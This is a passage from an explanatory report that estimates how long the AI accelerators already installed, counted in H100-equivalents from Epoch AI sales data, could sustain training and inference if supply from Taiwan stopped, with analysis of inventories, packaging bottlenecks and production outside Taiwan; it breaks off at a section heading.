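# How long the AI chips already in data centers could sustain AI if supply from Taiwan stopped

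## What a cutoff would stop and what has to be estimated

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized chips, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the advanced ones. One company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Most of the finished chips go abroad. According to *AI chips*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

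A *cutoff* here means a stop, for any reason, to shipments from Taiwan of chips and of parts for chips and servers. The obvious causes are a Chinese invasion or blockade, but an earthquake or a power shortage could also cause one. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Taiwan gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from natural gas, which has to arrive by ship, and TSMC alone used about 8% of the island's power in 2024. The paper nonetheless concludes that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably not interrupt chip production, because chipmakers earn enough to pay very high energy prices. The chips already in data centers elsewhere would remain after a cutoff, and one can estimate how much AI they could support and for how long.

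### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the vast numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require, many of them at the same time. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. GPUs were developed from graphics chips and still handle other work, such as genomics, while TPUs do little besides AI, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

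Developers need accelerators for two jobs. *Training* makes a model. Thousands of accelerators, joined by fast network links, process a huge body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Inference* runs the finished model to answer users or do work. Each answer occupies a few accelerators briefly, so inference can happen in many places at once, but it runs continuously and grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Many accelerators can do either job, so an owner who is short of chips can move some from one to the other.

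Chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count is misleading, so the usual unit is the *H100-equivalent*: a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) equates about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to one H100-equivalent, so 1.5 million Trainium2 chips count as about one million. The unit measures arithmetic but not memory or communication between chips, on which inference depends heavily, so it is a rougher guide to inference than to training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

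### From a design to a data center

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia take a year or longer to design an accelerator, turning a list of requirements into a blueprint of the circuit. Little of this work happens in Taiwan, so a cutoff would leave the blueprints intact, but the companies would have almost nowhere to get the chips made.

The next stage is fabrication, in which a factory prints the blueprint onto thin discs of silicon, layer by layer, in hundreds of steps. Taiwan does 92% of leading-edge processor fabrication, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is. That figure rests partly on research from 2021.

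A processor needs data delivered quickly, so each accelerator also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make practically all HBM, so the bottleneck for memory is more in South Korea than in Taiwan. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes how the memory makers then ship the HBM to TSMC, because TSMC also does the next step.

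That step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one working accelerator. TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), mounts them side by side on a base layer that carries data between them. TSMC holds about 90% of the advanced packaging market by Akimitsu's figures. A chip factory abroad offers only limited protection from a cutoff, because its processors may still have to be packaged in Taiwan. TSMC already fabricates Nvidia processors in Arizona, but in July 2026 they were still being flown to Taiwan for packaging, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) and *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026).

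Finally, workers mount the accelerator on a circuit board, the board in a server and the server in a rack. *Taiwan’s Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm*, a brief from the Swedish trade promotion agency Business Sweden, credits Taiwan with over 90% of the world's AI servers and names Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn as leading makers. That figure may include servers built abroad, since Taiwanese companies do not build everything in Taiwan. Foxconn, which has roughly 40% of the AI server market, is expanding its AI server production in Mexico, t.media reports. Assembly therefore depends more on Taiwanese firms than on Taiwan itself.

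Besides servers, a data center needs switches, network adapters, optical connections, and the older, simpler chips that manage power, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. The definition of a cutoff therefore includes parts, since a data center that cannot replace a failed switch may lose the use of accelerators that still work.

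Nvidia says in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that its supply chain is concentrated mainly in Asia, and in a later quarterly filing it names Taiwan and South Korea as the places its supply depends on. Buyers could not overcome a stoppage by paying more, because higher bids would not create packaging lines. Akimitsu distinguishes two ways a concentrated input can hurt those who need it: its price can rise, or it can become unobtainable. When the input is a small part of the final cost, like the gallium in a chip, a price rise hardly matters and the main danger is being unable to get it. Packaging accounts for more of the cost than gallium does, but in a cutoff it would also be unobtainable.

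### Growth would end before use

A cutoff would stop the supply of new chips, but owners of chips already in service would have good reason to keep running them. An H100 uses roughly $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000, according to figures cited in Epoch AI's analysis of the Iran war. Epoch AI therefore expects existing data centers to keep running through a severe energy shock, though some planned ones would never be built. A chip shortage would presumably raise rents, giving owners even more reason to keep old hardware running.

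A cutoff would stop the growth in computing power, which has been very fast. If computing power rises 2.6-fold in a year, about 60% of what is in place at the end of the year (1.6 of every 2.6 units) arrived during that year. Without that year's supply, users would still have everything they had at the start, but only about 40% of what they would otherwise have had. Many arguments about Taiwan and AI depend on which of these two comparisons a person has in mind.

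Published lifespans of AI chips are not estimates of how long chips would last after a cutoff. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that developers trained on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, similarly treats chip sales as a short-term concern because chips typically last only a few years, and chip factories as a long-term one. But chips leave frontier training largely because better ones replace them. Switching off a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same power and space is *economic retirement*, and during a cutoff there would be few newer ones. *Attrition*, the share of the installed stock lost for good each year, is a separate quantity and needs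 its own evidence.

### Three questions that sound like one

"How long would the stock last?" has no single answer, because people ask it about three different things.

One question is whether present services could keep running at today's volume of use. On the first day of a cutoff, they would run as before. After that, the threat is that chips would gradually fail, though better software would help offset the losses by getting more answers out of each chip. If demand kept climbing, providers would have to raise prices or ration access even while the chips were still in good condition.

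Another question is whether developers could still train models of today's scale. The machines that trained the latest models would still exist, so at first they could. But a large training run needs many closely connected accelerators, and losses that barely change the world total could cause problems in a single cluster. The owner would also have to reserve those accelerators for months while customers were bidding for every chip. How long the stock could support such training therefore depends on how owners choose to use it as well as on how many chips fail.

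Even if every existing chip kept working, capabilities might not keep rising at their former pace. That pace came from both more hardware and better methods, and a cutoff would end most of the hardware growth once the chips already on their way had arrived. It is debatable whether better methods could make up the difference. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on computing power would probably not slow the discovery of new methods dramatically.

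### The sum

All three questions can use the same calculation:

**effective compute for a task = (surviving stock + residual supply) × share given to the task × algorithmic efficiency**

- *Surviving stock* is the installed stock on the day the cutoff begins (all AI accelerators in working order in data centers, in H100-equivalents) minus what attrition has since taken away.
- *Residual supply* is the new accelerators that still arrive during the cutoff, from inventories and from factories outside Taiwan.
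- The *share given to the task* is the fraction of this hardware that its owners assign to, say, training frontier models or answering users.
- *Algorithmic efficiency* captures how little computation a given level of capability needs; it starts at 1 on the first day and reaches 2 when the same result takes half as much.

As an invented example, suppose the stock is 100 units and 40% of it goes to inference, which gives 40 units of effective compute at the start. A year into a cutoff, 5 units have failed, 10 new ones have arrived and efficiency has doubled, so effective compute is (95 + 10) × 0.4 × 2 = 84. That is more than twice the starting level, so today's services would be safe. Without the cutoff, if hardware had grown 2.6-fold, as it recently did in a year, effective compute would have reached 260 × 0.4 × 2 = 208. The cutoff would leave only 40% of that, so progress would slow sharply.

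The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It adds up chips regardless of location, although a hundred thousand accelerators spread over fifty sites cannot easily do the work of one large cluster. It also treats its factors as independent, but finding better algorithms takes computing power, so giving research a smaller share today may lower efficiency next year. Efficiency may also improve at different rates for training and inference, so the value of the last factor has to be chosen for the task.

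### Three lengths of cutoff

How much each factor matters depends on how long the shipments stop. A *short* cutoff lasts under six months. Installations could continue for a while after the last shipment, because chips take time to get from the seller into a working data center, a lag that You and colleagues note in their sales data. A *year-long* cutoff lasts about twelve months. At recent growth rates, the new computing power the world would miss out on in that time would exceed the entire stock it held at the start. A *protracted* cutoff lasts more than two years, which is long enough for attrition to add up, along with whatever other countries manage to build.

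Nobody knows which of these a real crisis would bring. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion of world microprocessor production falling to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Both figures are about recovering from a loss of Taiwanese production, which could take much longer than reopening a shipping lane.

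Many writers describe the dependence on Taiwan, but few have publicly tried to model what the existing chips could do without it. The LessWrong author calls their own thoughts on the question mostly speculation and writes, "I'd really like to see modeling work by more knowledgeable people". One of the few attempts, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, is a rough forum exercise on how an invasion would delay the very fast AI progress described in AI 2027, a detailed scenario. Much of its result depends on an estimate, taken from that scenario, that about half of past progress came from better algorithms.

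## Counting the chips in service

The estimate starts with the number of working AI chips on the day supply stops. Nobody keeps a public register of them, so researchers estimate the number from sales. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of how many AI chips the largest designers have sold since 2022. Its figures put total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing at the latest rate, it would reach about 32 million by the middle of 2026.

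### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate chip sales from revenue. The method starts with Nvidia's data center revenue and subtracts networking equipment, which leaves what Nvidia calls compute revenue. It then subtracts another 1 to 5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

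In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $11 billion of its new Blackwell chips. At about $37,000 each, that is roughly 300,000 chips. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these sales come to about 750,000 H100-equivalents.

Estimating the number of chips by dividing Nvidia's revenue by the price per chip can go wrong in two ways. In the nine months to October 2025, Nvidia's data center revenue was $131 billion, but only $111 billion of that was compute, so failing to exclude networking would overcount chips by 18%. Published prices often cover a whole server, which costs considerably more than the chips inside it, so treating them as chip prices would produce an undercount.

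Nvidia has given one good opportunity to check the results. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells, not counting China. He was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells. Using Huang's round numbers instead would add about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Nvidia's total.

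The other designers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what each one costs to make. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. The low figure comes from the US Commerce Department and may cover only chips made entirely in China.

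Such estimates can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based on the size of Amazon's new data centers and guesses about what share of the chips they held. Amazon then told investors it had "landed" 1.4 million. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to match in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

### The total and who designed it

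When the sales data first came out in January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at over 15 million H100-equivalents. The later figure of about 20 million covers sales through the end of 2025, more than half of them made that year. If the total kept growing at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reports for the year to mid-2026, it rose by about 60% in six months, to 32 million. Five more months at a similar pace would bring it to between 45 and 50 million by early December 2026. The mid-2026 and December estimates are extrapolations, so actual sales data for a given date is preferable where available.

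The most detailed breakdown available is the quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Its complete quarters run to the end of September 2025 and add up to 16.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 16 million after the cut to Trainium2. With that cut applied, the split is as follows (the shares do not add up to 100 because of rounding):

| Designer | Million H100-equivalents sold, 2022 to September 2025 | Share | Main evidence |
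|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 | 67% | Reported revenue, chip prices, shipment disclosures |
| Google | 2.8 | 18% | Broadcom's revenue, estimated production costs |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% | Partly disclosed revenue, chip prices |
| Amazon | 0.9 | 6% | One disclosure of chips delivered |
| Huawei | 0.6 | 4% | Outside analysts' estimates |

Epoch AI gives 90% ranges for most entries in the table, typically from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The ranges are narrower for Nvidia's main products. For example, Epoch AI estimates B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 at 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.16 to 1.61 million. The range for the new TPU v7 in the same quarter is proportionally wider, at 56,000 to 183,000.

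The total should be more certain than most of its parts because some errors cancel. In early 2026, two corrections moved the world total in opposite directions, each by roughly three-quarters of a million H100-equivalents. One was the Trainium2 cut. The other raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but the number of chips by only 5%, because Epoch AI had learned that Google switches to newer models faster than previously assumed. Errors in the prices assumed for Nvidia's chips would cancel less, because Nvidia accounts for two-thirds of the total. An error of a fifth in either direction seems possible for the total. That is only about two or three months of growth at recent rates, so for most purposes the date of the cutoff matters at least as much.

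### What one quarter adds

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI's January 2026 table gave a faster trend of 3.3-fold a year because it measured from 2022 and so included that surge. Growth may have slowed further since, but according to Epoch AI the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its newest generation, Rubin, through July 2026.

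Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Somala and You (2026) in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That one quarter added as much computing power as all the TPUs in Epoch AI's table from late 2022 to the middle of 2025. The number of chips shipped rose about 65% from the quarter before, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom began shipping a new model, the TPU 8i, during the quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

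Public numbers are enough to check the order of magnitude of Epoch AI's estimate. Broadcom's AI chip revenue for its third fiscal quarter was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Custom accelerators brought in about 65% of such revenue in 2025, and the bank HSBC expected Google to account for 78% of that business in 2026. Multiplying the three gives about $8.5 billion, which would buy about 700,000 TPU v7 chips at $12,000 each, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents. This is lower than Epoch AI's estimate, but reasonably close for a calculation that uses last year's proportions and a single price.

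More powerful chips have driven much of Nvidia's growth too, so a simple count of chips would miss it. According to Epoch AI's table, Nvidia sold 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, but the combined computing power of the chips it sold nearly tripled.

### How old the stock is

Fast growth makes for a young stock. The reasoning that put about 60% of the stock under a year old at 2.6-fold growth works for any yearly growth factor *g*:

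**share under one year old = 1 − 1/g**

**share under two years old = 1 − 1/g²**

**average age in years = 1 / ln(g)**

With *g* = 2.5, 60% of the computing power is under one year old and 84% is under two. The average age is about 1.1 years. The doubling time is nine months, so half of the computing power is less than nine months old.

These formulas assume steady growth, so they should be checked against actual sales. In Epoch AI's table, 70% of the computing power sold by the end of September 2025 was under one year old and 94% was under two, with an average age of about 0.8 years. The cut to Trainium2 barely changes these shares. The stock was younger than the formulas suggest because it had grown 3.3-fold in the preceding year, and the first formula gives 70% when the growth rate is set to 3.3. By mid-2026, after a year of 2.6-fold growth, the share under one year old would have fallen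 to about 62% and the share under two to just under 90%. The stock is therefore aging slowly, and 60% under one year and 84% under two are reasonable values for a cutoff that begins in late 2026 or in 2027.

A cutoff would end this constant renewal. Every chip would get a year older each year, with few new ones to bring the average down. Leaving out failures and new arrivals, a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would age like this:

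| Time since the cutoff began | Average age | Share over three years old |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1.1 years | 6% |
| One year | 2.1 years | 16% |
| Two years | 3.1 years | 40% |
| Three years | 4.1 years | 100% |

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. If that is roughly right, a short cutoff would end before age became a problem, and even after a year most of the computing power would come from chips less than two years old. In a long cutoff, much of the stock would reach that age range within a short period, because so much of it was bought at once. Nobody has yet seen how most of these chips behave at that age. The Blackwell generation made up about a third of the computing power in the table by September 2025, and nearly all of it had shipped in the preceding twelve months. If a design this widespread had a fault that appeared only after several years,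 it would affect much of the world's AI at around the same time.

Because the stock is young, there is also little old hardware to fall back on. Owners could return retired chips to service, but all the chips sold more than three years before the cutoff would add up to only about 6% of the total, even if they all still worked.

### Where the chips are

If the American share of 72% and the Chinese share of about 10% apply to a stock of 32 million H100-equivalents, about 23 million are in the United States, 3 million in China and 6 million elsewhere. Epoch AI calculates the shares from customs records and adds the chips that China makes itself.

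Customs records work well for products that nearly always cross a border, but less well when traders hide the destination. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI separately estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world total at the time, and the highest is 8%. Estimates of China's share could therefore be off by several percentage points, but smuggling has very little effect on estimates for the United States.

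Another way to locate chips is to list large computing clusters from public reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and found about 75% of the computing power in its data in the United States and 15% in China, which is close to the customs result. This method misses clusters that nobody has reported. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data to compare countries, warns that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds. Both methods show the United States in the lead, but the amount of computing power in China is less certain.

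Chinese companies legally rent computing power in other countries, so a chip's location does not determine who can use it. In peacetime, rented chips abroad work about as well for these companies as chips at home. If a war over Taiwan caused the cutoff, these rentals might end overnight. In that case, it would be safer to do the calculation separately for each side than to treat the world's chips as one pool.

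### What the count leaves out

The sales data omit several smaller designers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though most probably have only a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras and Groq also make accelerators. Epoch AI thinks that together these chips provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. That share could grow. CRN reports that Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first custom chip in the same quarter as the TPU 8i. Epoch AI has since added one small designer, the Chinese company Cambricon, which barely changed the total. The roughly 110,000 AI chips Cambricon sold in 2025 have about as much computing power as 29,000 H100s.

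The data start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others, so they also omit older chips. Nvidia was selling about 70,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in mid-2022. If its sales had been doubling every year before that, everything it sold earlier would total less than 400,000, or about 1% of the mid-2026 stock. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but the resulting error is limited because all the chips in the table from 2022 make up less than 1% of the mid-2026 total.

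The lag between delivery and use is a more serious problem, because Epoch AI tries to count chips once they have been delivered. If the lag averaged three months, only chips sold at least three months ago would be in service, about a fifth fewer than the headline total. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, a critical look at the industry's finances, Zitron (2026) suggests a much larger backlog, estimating that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs are sitting in warehouses. Tracking data centers individually could provide a check. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* does this for 86 sites, but they hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

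### What the unit leaves out

According to Epoch AI, the H100-equivalent suits training best, because arithmetic is usually the bottleneck there. In inference the bottleneck is often memory. A model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Its speed then depends more on its *memory bandwidth*, the amount of data it can read from memory per second, than on its peak operations. The amount of memory also matters, because it limits how large a model the chip can hold and how many users it can serve at once.

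An H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Nvidia's B200 and B300 count the same as each other, though the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory. Amazon's Trainium2 has roughly as much memory as an H100 but counts as only two-thirds of one.

Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index to also account for memory and communication between chips. The index is the basis for the 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity to run AI agents that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that growth rate, the formula for age implies that about 78% of this capacity comes from chips less than a year old. An estimate of how a cutoff would affect AI services should therefore give the newest chips more weight than H100-equivalents give them. Losing a tenth of the H100-equivalents would reduce AI services much more if the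 lost chips were new than if they were old.

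## Estimating what supply would still arrive

Accelerators would keep reaching data centers after the last shipment left Taiwan. Some would already be abroad in warehouses, on aircraft or in server factories, and this stock would run out within weeks or months. Factories outside Taiwan would also keep making a few new ones for as long as the cutoff lasted. The estimate measures the stock in weeks of normal deliveries and the new production as a percentage of the normal rate.

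### What Nvidia has in stock

Nvidia's inventory was $39.7 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026). Companies record inventory at what it cost them, so the conversion into weeks has to use costs too:

**weeks of supply = inventory ÷ (quarterly cost of revenue ÷ 13)**

For the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Its cost of revenue was therefore about $29 billion, or $2.2 billion a week, and its inventory equaled nearly 18 weeks of that cost. Dividing the inventory by weekly revenue instead would give less than five weeks.

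Eighteen weeks still far overestimates what Nvidia could deliver in a cutoff, because most of the inventory is unfinished. Nvidia's filing for the previous quarter breaks down the inventory. The last column uses that quarter's cost of revenue, which Nvidia (2026) reported as $24.1 billion.

| Inventory | January 2026 | July 2026 | Weeks of supply in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion | 6 |
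| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 7 |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion | 4 |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion | 17 |

The total grew by almost half in six months, but finished goods fell by a fifth. The remaining finished goods would have lasted only three weeks at the following quarter's faster pace. Most of the growth was in raw materials, which Epoch AI assumes are mainly high-bandwidth memory. That memory would be of little use in a cutoff if nobody could join it to processors.

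Work in process is harder to interpret because it mixes bare processors with nearly finished accelerators. Epoch AI assumes equal numbers of each. Its figures for late 2025 imply that a bare processor accounts for about 13% of an accelerator's component cost, and a processor with its memory and packaging for about 91%. Most of the difference is memory, which makes up 63% of component spending. On these assumptions, the $13.4 billion of work in process represents about seven weeks' worth of packaged accelerators and another seven weeks' worth of bare processors. Adding the finished goods brings the total for packaged accelerators to about 11 weeks' worth.

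Production times give a slightly lower estimate. Epoch AI estimates that chips are packaged about eight weeks before they ship, so at a steady pace about eight weeks' worth of accelerators should be between packaging and shipment. Both methods are rough. Nvidia's inventory also includes networking equipment and gaming chips, and the first method assumes that Nvidia holds about as many weeks' supply of those as of AI chips. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, and Epoch AI assumes that they keep no finished stock. A range of 8 to 11 weeks is reasonable for the industry.

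The most uncertain part of the calculation is how much of this would be outside Taiwan on a given day. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so its unfinished products are with contractors, many of them Taiwanese. Accelerators are valuable enough to send by air, so those in transit probably amount to less than a week's deliveries. Warning time could matter more. If a crisis built up over a month, companies could fly out much of their packaged stock, but an earthquake would trap whatever was on the island.

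*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also reports that Nvidia had $390 billion in supply commitments in October. None of this money belongs in an estimate of existing chips, because commitments are agreements to buy things that suppliers may not have made yet. Insider attributes the latest increase mainly to long-term memory contracts. Counting the commitments at $2.2 billion a week would wrongly add more than three years of supply.

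### Chips that are sold but not yet running

Buyers hold chips as well. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Nvidia warns in its annual report that shortages of data centers and energy could hold back its sales. It also gives some customers between 90 days and a year to pay, to help them with large data center projects, which suggests that chips can arrive long before customers earn anything from them.

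The number of chips delivered but not yet in use is much less certain than Nvidia's inventory. If chips enter use three months after delivery, 13 weeks of deliveries would be waiting. Zitron's figure of more than $200 billion worth of GPUs in warehouses would equal at least 24 weeks of deliveries, based on Nvidia's data center revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That seems high, since an idle H100 costs its owner more than $15,000 a year in lost rent, and a few months is more plausible.

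Chips waiting for power would make the start of a cutoff look mild. The amount of computing power in use could keep growing for months after shipments stopped, as builders finished data centers and utilities connected them. But the estimated total of 45 to 50 million H100-equivalents for December 2026 is based on sales, so it already includes these chips, and adding them as new supply would count them twice. They belong in the residual supply only if the starting stock counts only chips in operation.

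Some chips have to be subtracted from the estimate instead. Nvidia's direct customers include server manufacturers, so a chip can count as sold while it is still in a factory in Taiwan. If four weeks' worth of sold chips were still there when the cutoff began, the usable stock would be about 7% smaller than an estimate based on sales.

### The scarcest step sets the output

Once the existing goods had run out, new accelerators could come only from factories elsewhere. An accelerator needs a processor, memory, packaging and a complete server, and having more of one does not make up for a lack of another:

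**output = the smallest of (processors, memory, packaging, server parts)**

Each quantity in the formula is the number of accelerators that the supply of one input would be enough for. If factories outside Taiwan could supply processors for 80 accelerators, memory for 90, server parts for 60 and packaging for 5, they could complete only 5 accelerators, even if the supply of processors doubled.

Epoch AI compared what Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025 with world production to find the scarcest step in making AI chips. The four companies used over 90% of both CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. That suggests packaging and memory limited the number of AI chips, while there was plenty of capacity to make the processors, most of it used for phone and computer chips.

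TSMC does about 90% of advanced fabrication. Other companies do the remaining 10% or so, which is nearly as much as the four designers used. Measured in wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, Samsung and Intel together could almost have met the AI industry's needs in 2025, but their factories cannot make chips designed for TSMC's, and there would be hardly anywhere to package the chips they did make.

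Processors have become less plentiful since then. The website Live in the Future, citing the research firm TrendForce, reports that AI took 36% of TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometer chips in 2026, up from 5% in 2025. Part of that increase reflects AI companies moving from older processes to this one, so their total use of wafers did not necessarily rise sevenfold. In a cutoff, packaging would still limit supply more than processors would, because so little of it happens outside Taiwan.

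### Arizona's processors and where to package them

TSMC's Arizona factories are the best source of processors outside Taiwan because they use TSMC's own manufacturing processes, which means Nvidia can have the same design made there without redrawing it. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona factories would eventually produce more than 600,000 wafers a year. By Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 400,000 wafers in 2025.

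Arizona could not contribute that much in late 2026. The factory that makes Nvidia's processors there uses a 4-nanometer process, which suits the Blackwell generation, but Rubin and Google's TPU v7 need 3-nanometer production. Apple and other customers also want the factory's wafers. In July 2026 the processors were still going to Taiwan for packaging, so after a cutoff they would at first pile up in Arizona.

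Amkor, a US chip-packaging company, broke ground on a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and said that production would begin in early 2028. That would be too late to help in the first year of a cutoff starting in late 2026 or early 2027. Intel already packages chips in New Mexico. Its method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), connects chips through small pieces of silicon set into the base, while CoWoS usually puts a larger connecting layer under all of them.

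Intel's method is the most promising alternative to TSMC's, but its use for large AI chips is only beginning. Live in the Future reports that the memory maker SK Hynix has been testing it with high-bandwidth memory and that Google and Amazon have been evaluating it for their next chips, with production commitments expected by late 2026. Deliveries would come much later. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is preparing its AI chips to work with both methods, which is good protection against a cutoff if done beforehand.

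Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%. Current output outside Taiwan is probably well under the remaining 10%, because ASE, the largest independent packaging company, is also Taiwanese and does much of its advanced work on the island.

Packaging capacity takes less time to add than a chip factory takes to build. According to Epoch AI's sources, TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 by the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 by the end of 2025. TSMC had experienced staff, working production lines and nearby suppliers. Companies trying to repeat this during a cutoff would have fewer of these, but their customers would be willing to pay very high prices.

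### Samsung, Intel and China

Samsung is the only company outside Taiwan that makes advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory and also does advanced packaging. It could in principle build a whole accelerator, but only from designs made for its factories. One candidate is a design from Groq, whose technology Nvidia has licensed. Groq chose Samsung in 2023 to make its next generation of chips. Groq's designs keep data in memory on the processor itself, so they need no high-bandwidth memory and can avoid the packaging bottleneck.

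Nvidia said in August 2026 that its Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for inference (running trained models to answer users), was in full production. If Samsung makes the processors and server makers can get the other parts, production could continue through a cutoff. The accelerator would help much more with inference than with training, because a chip without high-bandwidth memory holds only a small part of a large model. Intel also makes advanced processors, but they are mostly its own designs for ordinary computers and servers, and it could not switch a production line to Nvidia's chips on request.

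Chinese factories would also keep running. Huawei accounted for about 4% of the computing power sold through September 2025, but some of its chips contained processors made abroad. Production that relies only on Chinese factories might equal about 2% of the world's normal deliveries. Those chips would go almost entirely to Chinese users, so an estimate for the United States should leave them out.

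### Memory from South Korea and the United States

Memory from SK Hynix and Samsung's factories in South Korea would be less of a problem, provided the crisis did not spread to them. Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so the crisis could still disrupt its supply. SK Hynix also depends on Taiwan because TSMC makes the bottom layer of HBM4, its newest high-bandwidth memory, which Rubin uses.

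In mid-2026 memory was very scarce. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, expects little new factory capacity before 2027 or 2028 and cites a warning from SK Hynix's leadership that the shortage could last until 2030. For AI chips, a cutoff would probably turn this shortage into a surplus, because accelerator makers would have so little packaging that they could use only a small part of the high-bandwidth memory South Korea produces. Stockpiles like Nvidia's would then last much longer than six weeks. Today's memory shortage is therefore a poor basis for predicting output in a cutoff.

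### Boards, networking and power parts

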